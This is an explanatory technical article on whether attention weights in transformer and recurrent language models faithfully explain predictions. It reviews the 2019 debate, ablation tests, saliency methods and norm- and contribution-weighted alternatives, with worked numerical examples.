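# Attention weights as explanations and as training signals in transformer language models

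## How attention works and what counts as an explanation

Attention is the operation that moves information from word to word inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each time it updates a token's vector, it computes attention weights, which set how much that token draws on itself and on every token before it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They wrote that it "could yield more interpretable models" and printed some of the weights in an appendix, where many of the patterns seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

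Reading attention weights has become a standard way to study how a language model uses its input, as Cunningham and Cirone note in *Contribution Weights* (2026), which criticizes the practice. Researchers have also started to use the weights as training signals. Both uses rest on the assumption that a token with a large weight mattered. Whether that is true depends on what a weight measures.

### One attention head

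An attention head is the smallest unit that produces a set of attention weights. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The head matches queries with keys and passes on the information in the value vectors.

To update token *i*, the head computes an attention score for each token *j* it may draw on. The score is the dot product of token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products.

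$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, $v_j$ is the value vector of token *j*, and $y_i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors.

Suppose a head is processing the third token of a text, and its scores for the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The value vectors in this example have two entries, though those in real models often have 64 or 128.

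| Token | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 3) |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (4, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. With the unrounded weights, the weighted sum is about (0.43, 0.73).

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10, for example, give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A token's weight can therefore fall while its own score stays the same, because another token's score rose.

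The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is a technical adjustment that keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64-entry keys of the original model, raw scores would typically have a magnitude of around 8. Softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one token, and the gradients that training relies on would almost vanish.

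Finally, the head multiplies its weighted sum by a fourth learned matrix, the output projection, to produce a vector of the same length as the token's vector. The model then adds this result to the token's vector.

### From one head to a whole model

Each attention layer in the original transformer ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could pick up different relations between tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, and every layer adds its result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. GPT-3 stacks 96 pairs of these layers. After the last pair, the model converts the final token's total into probabilities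 for the next token.

A language model must not have access to the next token when predicting it. Because the model processes a whole text at once during training, it needs a causal mask, which sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. Researchers can use the same method, called attention masking, to block attention between any two tokens.

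Few current models use the classic multi-head attention of the 2017 transformer. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts attention types across 138 entries in a gallery of model architectures, and only 4 use it. Some 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory, and 36 use latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. Both types still produce attention weights. But 23 of the entries include layers such as Gated DeltaNet, which keep a compressed running summary of the text. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* explains that these layers form no token-to-token matrix. In Qwen3-Next, three of every four blocks are of this type, so its attention weights cover only a quarter of the places where information moves between tokens.

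The rule that weights sum to one also has exceptions. Softmax makes a head distribute all its weight even when no available token is relevant, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls a "forced choice". In many models, much of the spare weight goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash instead add a learned extra term to the softmax denominator, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). If that term were 1 in the example above, the three weights would shrink to 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, and about 8% of the weight would go to no token.

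### Why the weights look like importance

For a given head, each token has one attention weight. The weights sum to one, so they look like shares of responsibility, and they make an attractive heat map over the text. They also seem to require no extra computation, since the model has to compute them anyway, whereas testing which tokens mattered by removing them takes at least one more run of the model.

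*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) bases a training method on this reading. Its hypothesis is that when a language model judges a response, "the tokens that get more attention are more important". The method prompts a model to choose the better of two responses, takes the attention weights from the token that states its choice, and averages them over all the heads of one layer.

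A text of 1,000 tokens yields 500,500 attention weights in a single head, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces more than 500 million. To reduce these to one number per token, for example by averaging, someone has to choose which layer to read and how to combine the heads. The attention formula doesn't specify either.

Attention weights also take more work to obtain than it might seem, because fast implementations never store them. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a method that works through the keys in blocks and updates the output as it goes, which made attention two to four times faster than the standard version. The softmax denominator is complete only after the last block, and by then the program has discarded the earlier scores. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) report in *OrigaMI* that kernels of this type are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for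 serving language models, and that they had to write a special version to extract the weights. (They call the weights "attention scores", a common but confusing usage.) Attention still takes fewer computing resources than the alternatives. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, promote an attention-based importance score partly because it cuts memory use by 22% and delay by 30%.

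### Where a head reads, what it takes, and what depends on it

Asking which tokens mattered involves three separate questions: where the head's weight went, what the head took from those tokens, and whether the final output depended on it. The attention weights show only where the weight went.

In an attention head, queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while the value matrix and output projection determine what it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues show that these two operations are mathematically separate, and they found odd side effects of this in small one-layer models. A head that looks back to "keep" can make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. But it takes the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at", so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which inspecting the attention weights would not reveal.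 A token's contribution is what its weighted value vector adds to the output, and it depends on the vector's length and direction as well as on the attention weight.

A token influences the model's output to the extent that the output changes when someone removes or alters the token, or blocks access to it. Removing part of the input or the model to see what changes is called ablation. Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of chosen tokens to zero in one layer after another, let the effects carry through the rest of the model, and measure how much worse the model predicts the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but treats its identity as unknown, and measures how much less probable the model's response becomes. A token could score high on one of these tests and low on the other.

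A token may also contribute a great deal to one head's output without influencing the answer, because later layers don't use what it added or because another head supplies the same information.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

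An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. A person who finds an attention map sensible learns only that it matches what a person would have looked at.

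Researchers can treat an attention heat map as a claim about which tokens matter and test it by ablation. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked tokens should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those tokens should barely change it (sufficiency). The test's weakness is that a ranking assumes each token matters independently of the others, but in a phrase like "not bad", each word's effect depends on the other.

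Attention had a reputation for being "inherently interpretable" until several papers disputed it in 2019. Jacovi and Goldberg replied that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it. They also thought it too strict to label explanations simply "faithful" or "unfaithful", since every explanation simplifies and some input will always show where it differs from the model. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which task. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

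### Reasoning tokens, answer tokens and reinforcement learning

The same distinction applies to text that a model writes about its own work. Many current models produce a long reasoning trace, made up of reasoning tokens (also called thinking tokens or chain of thought), before the answer tokens meant for the user. The model generates both parts in the same way, one token at a time, and each answer token can attend to both the prompt and the trace.

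Reasoning tokens read like an explanation, but they can strongly influence a model's answer while poorly describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph et al., 2025) compares them to notes on a whiteboard, written by someone who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The notes have to be useful to the writer, but nobody else needs to understand them. The paper gives the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before. A variant could add ten to every number it writes down and subtract ten whenever it reads one back. Its trace would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong at every step, but the program would still report the correct answer, 42.

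Developers train models to reason in this way largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses and training makes the better ones more likely. One common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model samples a group of responses, 16 in the case of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and each response receives a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation: $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in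 proportion to the advantage, with limits on how much the model can change. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token in a response gets the same advantage. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format, so a pointless step in a correct response got the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem.

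## Tests that change the attention weights and watch the prediction

The main dispute over attention as explanation began in 2019, with models much simpler than today's language models. Most were text classifiers. A recurrent network processed the text, one attention layer combined the network's outputs into a single vector, and an output layer turned that vector into a label such as "positive review". Each word had only one attention weight, so researchers didn't have to choose which layer or head to examine.

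In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction. Neither was true in most of their experiments.

### How the classifiers used attention

Jain and Wallace's main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions. It produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state, which can hold information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer assigns each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states. For a task with two labels, the prediction is

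$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state of word *t*, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The formula shows how changing the attention weights could have little effect on the prediction. The prediction depends only on the weighted average of $\theta \cdot h_t$ across the hidden states. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6. If the BiLSTM produces hidden states that all have values near −4.6, any set of attention weights will give a prediction near 0.01.

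### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of word importance. The gradient measures how quickly the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They ranked the words of each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested a simpler model that encodes each word without information from its neighbors.

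| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Patients with diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

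A low τ doesn't prove that attention is wrong, since neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth. Kendall's τ also counts every word, so disagreement about the order of a hundred irrelevant words can hide agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged both problems, but replied that noise from irrelevant words should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On nearly every dataset, those two agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace couldn't rule out that attention agrees with the other measures on the top few words.

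The last column of the table suggests a cause. When the model encodes words separately, a weight on "waste" applies only to that word. In a BiLSTM, the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which may contain information from the whole review.

### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Next, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. In one negative film review, the model had put a lot of weight on "waste", but the median shuffle changed its prediction by only 0.006. They found many similar cases in other datasets, even where a single word held most of the weight. Patients the model classed as diabetic were an exception. A few words in their records strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving the weight off those words changed the prediction a lot.

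Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which for each text were the weights that differed most from the original while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, and that a heat map highlighting either one is therefore misleading.

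### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored all computation before the attention layer and asked only whether the weights correctly ranked the vectors that the layer received. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Some models applied attention only to words, and others applied it to words and then to sentences.

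To remove an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so they again summed to one. This kept the combined vector from shrinking in a way that never occurred in training. Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the top item had 0.4 more weight than the random one, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84% to 90% of the texts. Serrano and Smith suggested that several sentences may each have been enough to reveal the topic or rating, but still found the result surprising because these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

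They then removed items one at a time, from most to least attended, and counted how many removals it took to change the label. If the ranking is good, few removals should be enough. For comparison, they removed items in random order, in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight.

Attention usually did better than random order but worse than the gradient. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. Attention was better at picking out a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing the most attended item changed the label more often than removing the item with the highest gradient.

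In recurrent models that attended to words, the label often stayed the same until most of the words were removed, so the few most highly weighted words could not have been the only reason for it. The cause again seems to be that the encoder mixes information between words. Labels changed much sooner when the encoder could only combine a word with its two neighbors on either side, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a "fail-safe indicator".

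### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but objected to the tests that used shuffled and adversarial weights. They rebuilt the BiLSTM for six of the classification datasets and proposed four tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention. They trained versions in which every word had the same fixed weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the AG News dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The loss was larger on the diabetes dataset, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Shuffling weights that barely affect accuracy shows little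 about attention in general, and a heat map of those weights should not be offered as an explanation either.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to measure how much attention weights vary without an adversary. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the models learned similar weights. On the records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models. It is therefore less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different adversarial weights for those patients, but a heat map that depends on the random starting point is also a poor explanation.

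In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights pointed to informative words. They took the weights the BiLSTM had computed for each text and imposed them on a small network that processes each word separately. They then trained this network and measured its F1.

| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
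| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's attention weights worked better than those the small network learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter for the task.

The last row of the table comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. Its training loss was

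$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's prediction $\hat{y}_a$ is from the original model's $\hat{y}_b$, and the second measures how much their attention weights differ. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart.

Such models exist. On IMDb, one of them reached a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, and still had an F1 of 0.905. On most datasets, though, making the weights this different changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the poor results in the table's last row as evidence that a model learns something meaningful in ordinary training that an adversary can't easily replace. But the IMDb model classified reviews well even though its weights were a worse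 guide to the words than equal weights were. Its recurrent part had presumably moved the useful information to other positions. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's attention weights point to informative words.

### "An" explanation and "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the logic of the adversarial tests, arguing that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily *the* explanation. For example, a review might call a film both "boring" and "a waste of time", and either phrase could justify a negative label. A heat map that highlights only one of them would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this reply and thought a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such cases.

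The word "was" is harder to defend as an alternative reason for a negative review. The hidden state at "was" may well encode the review's negative sentiment, because the BiLSTM computed that state with access to the rest of the review. A large weight there would correctly show which vector the attention layer used, and would mislead only someone who read it as a measure of the word's importance. Some of the other adversarial examples are less troubling. One bAbI text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights favored the second "garden" and the adversarial weights favored the first, but both give the same answer.

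Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a finished model, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model with different ones, so the two experiments test different things. Overwriting a finished model's attention weights leaves everything else the same, so the result applies to that model. However, its attention layer might never compute such weights for any text, and the search for them can pick a new set for each text independently. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought this allowed far too much freedom.

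A newly trained model has to compute its weights for all texts with one set of parameters. But its hidden states change too, and its weights may accurately describe what the new model does. Such a model shows that many attention maps are compatible with the same predictions, but not that the original model's map was wrong. The shuffling experiment tests the original model. If 100 random shuffles of the weights barely change a prediction, then how the model distributed its weight made little difference to that prediction, even if no attention layer would ever produce the shuffled weights.

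### Why many sets of weights give the same output

Attention weights can sometimes change without affecting the prediction because different weights can give the same weighted sum of value vectors. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 give a weighted sum of 1, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If we read the weights as measures of importance, the middle token hardly matters in the first case but matters far more than the others in the second.

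Keeping an output vector with *d* entries fixed places *d* conditions on the weights, which must also sum to one. If a text has more than *d* + 1 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights satisfy these conditions. For a head with 64-entry value vectors and a text of 1,000 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 935 independent directions without changing the head's output. The 2019 classifiers had even more freedom relative to their size because their final output was a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that an average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so it was unsurprising that Jain and Wallace found other weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

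*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) formally defines this non-uniqueness. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and the rows of $T$ are the vectors they multiply, the head's output is $AT$. Adding to $A$ any matrix $\tilde{A}$ for which $\tilde{A}T = 0$ leaves that output unchanged. The definition also requires that the head be able to compute the new weights from queries and keys, and counting equations doesn't show whether it can. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the adversarial weights on much the same grounds.

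Researchers have tried to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) calls the remainder "effective attention". Tokens in BERT, an early transformer, give a lot of attention to the separator that marks the end of a sentence, and most of that attention has no effect. But effective attention weights need not be positive or sum to one, so they no longer look like shares of importance. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction, "efficient attention", which keeps the weights a probability distribution.

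Different attention weights can give the same output, but this is a weaker argument against attention as an explanation than it may seem, because the head still used one particular set of weights. Similarly, someone who added 3 and 4 to get 7 used those numbers, even though 2 and 5 have the same sum. However, since another set of weights would have given the same result, the details of a heat map may make no difference to the output.

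### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention for this purpose in the first place. Most papers in the dispute wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader was a developer who needs faithful explanations. Saliency methods exist to answer that question. One simple method multiplies a word's input vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector:

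$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of word *i* and $f_c(x)$ is the model's output for label *c*. The gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the word, and multiplying it by the vector estimates how much the actual word contributed. Gradients can be close to zero when a model is confident, so the method of integrated gradients averages them over a series of inputs from a blank text to the real one. Occlusion methods erase each word in turn.

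Saliency methods typically cover the whole path from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe only one point on that path, where the model may already have mixed the words together. The simpler saliency methods need only one extra backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients themselves.

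Saliency methods have problems of their own. As Bastings and Filippova acknowledge, erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes experiments on image classifiers in which researchers scrambled a model's parameters or trained it on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods tested fully passed these checks, and many of the others produced much the same picture whether or not the model had learned anything. Chaszczewicz also cites later findings that attribution methods correlate little with one another, which weakens the argument that attention is a poor explanation because it correlates little with any one of them.

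Some direct evidence supports attention as an explanation. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) put the most attended hidden state of every text in a dataset into one group, the second most attended into the next, and so on, then estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which computes scores with a small neural network, groups with higher attention carried more information, though the order meant little when the weights were close together. Because the method pools many texts, it can't show that the heat map for any one of them is right.

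Bastings and Filippova's argument still holds for the question they posed. The failures of saliency methods are a good reason to check those methods by ablation, but they don't make attention better at identifying important words. Attention weights are more useful for studying what individual heads do, which Bastings and Filippova consider a legitimate aim. They also accept that attention may help other users, and cite an experiment in which attention trained on human rationales helped people complete a task faster.

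### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The problem of mixing carries over to transformers. After the first attention layer, a token's vector can contain information from other tokens, and each further layer adds more. A large weight on "waste" in layer 20 therefore applies to whatever the model has stored at that position. Non-uniqueness also carries over, because a text often has far more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries.

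The finding that attention hardly matters in BiLSTMs does not carry over to transformers. A BiLSTM can move information between words without attention, so the attention layer on top of it can be nearly redundant, but a standard transformer needs attention to move that information. Earlier results from machine translation had already shown that attention can matter more. Bastings and Filippova report that equal attention weights greatly reduced translation quality, whereas random ones barely affected text classification.

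*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) attributes the 2019 results to gating. When a classifier reads a single text, its attention layer acts as a gate that lets more or less of each word through. In translation or question answering, the weights also depend on something else, such as the translation so far or the question, and the paper argues that the results are little evidence about this kind of attention. Gating can't be the whole explanation, because Jain and Wallace also found weak correlations in question answering.

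The experiments are harder to repeat on a transformer. Changing the weights in one layer changes the queries and keys in every later layer, so researchers can't hold the rest of the computation fixed as Jain and Wallace did. A transformer also has no single weight per word to shuffle, and a head can give a token a large weight while the token's value vector adds almost nothing. The type of attention may matter too. Jain and Wallace found broadly similar results for additive and scaled dot-product attention, but Wen and colleagues found that dot-product attention, which transformers use, tracked informative hidden states less well. Serrano and Smith warned that label changes would be too coarse a measure for language models, where almost any change to the input might alter the next word.

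*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention maps can suggest plausible hypotheses about a model, and the dispute led researchers to test such hypotheses by intervening on the attention heads.

### A legal model from 2025

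Researchers still offer attention weights as explanations. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts which laws are relevant to a court case from a description of the case. Sentence-BERT, a transformer, turns each sentence of the description into a vector. For each law, three attention heads then weight the sentences, using a query computed from the text of that law. The explanation for a prediction is the highest-weighted sentence from each head, so it has at most three sentences.

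The explanations look sensible. For example, when the model predicted that the European Convention on Human Rights' ban on discrimination applied to a case, it highlighted a sentence in which the applicant alleged that officers had repeatedly mentioned his Roma origin. Pawar and colleagues discuss the 2019 dispute and agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that attention can be one explanation among several. Their model also avoids the main problem of the recurrent classifiers because it encodes each sentence separately, so a weight on a sentence refers to that sentence.

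Pawar and colleagues checked the explanations by ablation. They removed the highlighted sentences and counted how often the model stopped predicting the law (necessity), then gave the model only those sentences and counted how often it still predicted the law (sufficiency).

| Dataset | Average sentences per test case | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian court cases, 100 sections of the penal code | 57 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
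| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

For the European cases, the highlighted sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because the case descriptions are long and repetitive, in which case other sentences might also have been enough. They did not run the same test on sentences chosen at random or by gradient, as Serrano and Smith had done in 2019. Without that comparison, the 90.2% doesn't establish that attention identified the sentences that mattered, because the articles might be easy to predict from almost any few sentences.

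## Why a heavily attended token can contribute almost nothing

If a token's value vector is very short, even a large attention weight on it adds little to a head's output. If two tokens' weighted value vectors point in opposite directions, they can cancel each other out. Both effects occur within a single attention layer, and mixing across layers adds further complications.

### The length of the value vector

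Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token adds to a head's output. The output projection is a linear operation, so a head would get the same result if it projected each value vector first and added them up afterwards:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = v_j W_O$$

Here $W_O$ is the output projection, $\tilde{v}_j$ is the projected value vector of token *j*, and $o_i$ is the vector that the head adds to token *i*. Norm-weighted attention is $\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\|$, the attention weight times the length of the projected value vector.

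Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to the 144 heads of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. For ordinary words, length was almost unrelated to attention weight, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token the correlation was −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most also tended to give it the shortest vectors. These short vectors explain why BERT's heavy attention to the separator has so little effect.

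The rarer a word was in BERT's training data, the longer its projected value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words like "the" in a way that a heat map of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared a German-to-English translation model's attention with word pairs matched by people. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest attention weight or the one with the highest norm-weighted attention. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with norm-weighted attention. Norm-weighted attention beat one dedicated alignment program (28.4%) but not another (21.0%). This is mainly evidence of plausibility, since the model may not have relied on the same word pairs as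 a human translator.

Weighting attention by vector norm doesn't help with every task. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a small classifier to find made-up passages in AI-written text from the attention patterns of Llama-3-8B. Norm-weighted attention gave a higher F1 score than raw attention on news summaries (44.5 against 42.7), but a slightly lower one on question answering (55.6 against 56.3). A classifier can use any pattern that accompanies an error, including attention to tokens that contribute nothing, so this is a weak test of which measure better describes contribution.

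### The direction of the value vector

Norm-weighted attention counts two long vectors as large contributions even if they cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the head's output. Their contribution weight follows from the formula above. Taking the dot product of both sides with $o_i$ gives

$$\|o_i\|^2 = \sum_j \langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle$$

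Dividing by $\|o_i\|^2$ turns the left side into 1 and each term on the right into a token's contribution weight:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

The contributions therefore sum to one, as attention weights do. The second form splits each contribution into the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector relative to the output's length, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, so a contribution can be negative.

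In the three-token example from the first section, the value vectors were (0.1, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). If we treat these vectors as already projected, the output is about (0.43, 0.73), with a length of 0.85.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4% |
| Second | 0.24 | 3.53 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Third | 0.09 | 4.71 | 0.50 | 21% |

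The first token gets two thirds of the attention but contributes 4% of the output. Most of this gap comes from differences in the lengths of the tokens' vectors. Norm-weighted attention, which accounts for length but not direction, gives the three tokens shares of 6%, 63% and 31% when rescaled to sum to one. Accounting for direction as well shifts about ten percentage points from the third token to the second, because the output points mostly the same way as the second token's vector.

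Suppose the third token's value vector were (−4, 0). The contributions would be −3%, 86% and 17%. The most heavily attended token's contribution would be slightly negative, although its weight and value vector have not changed. A token's contribution therefore also depends on the other tokens the head attends to.

Removing a token can change the output even when the token's contribution weight is zero. Suppose two tokens have weighted vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to an output of (0, 1). The first vector is at right angles to the output, so its contribution weight is zero. Without it, the output would be (−1, 1), which is longer and points 45 degrees away from the original.

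Cunningham and Cirone also define a version for a whole layer, which compares each weighted vector with the combined output of all the heads. These contributions sum to one over all heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small share of the total. Attention weights, by contrast, sum to one within each head, even when the head's output is small.

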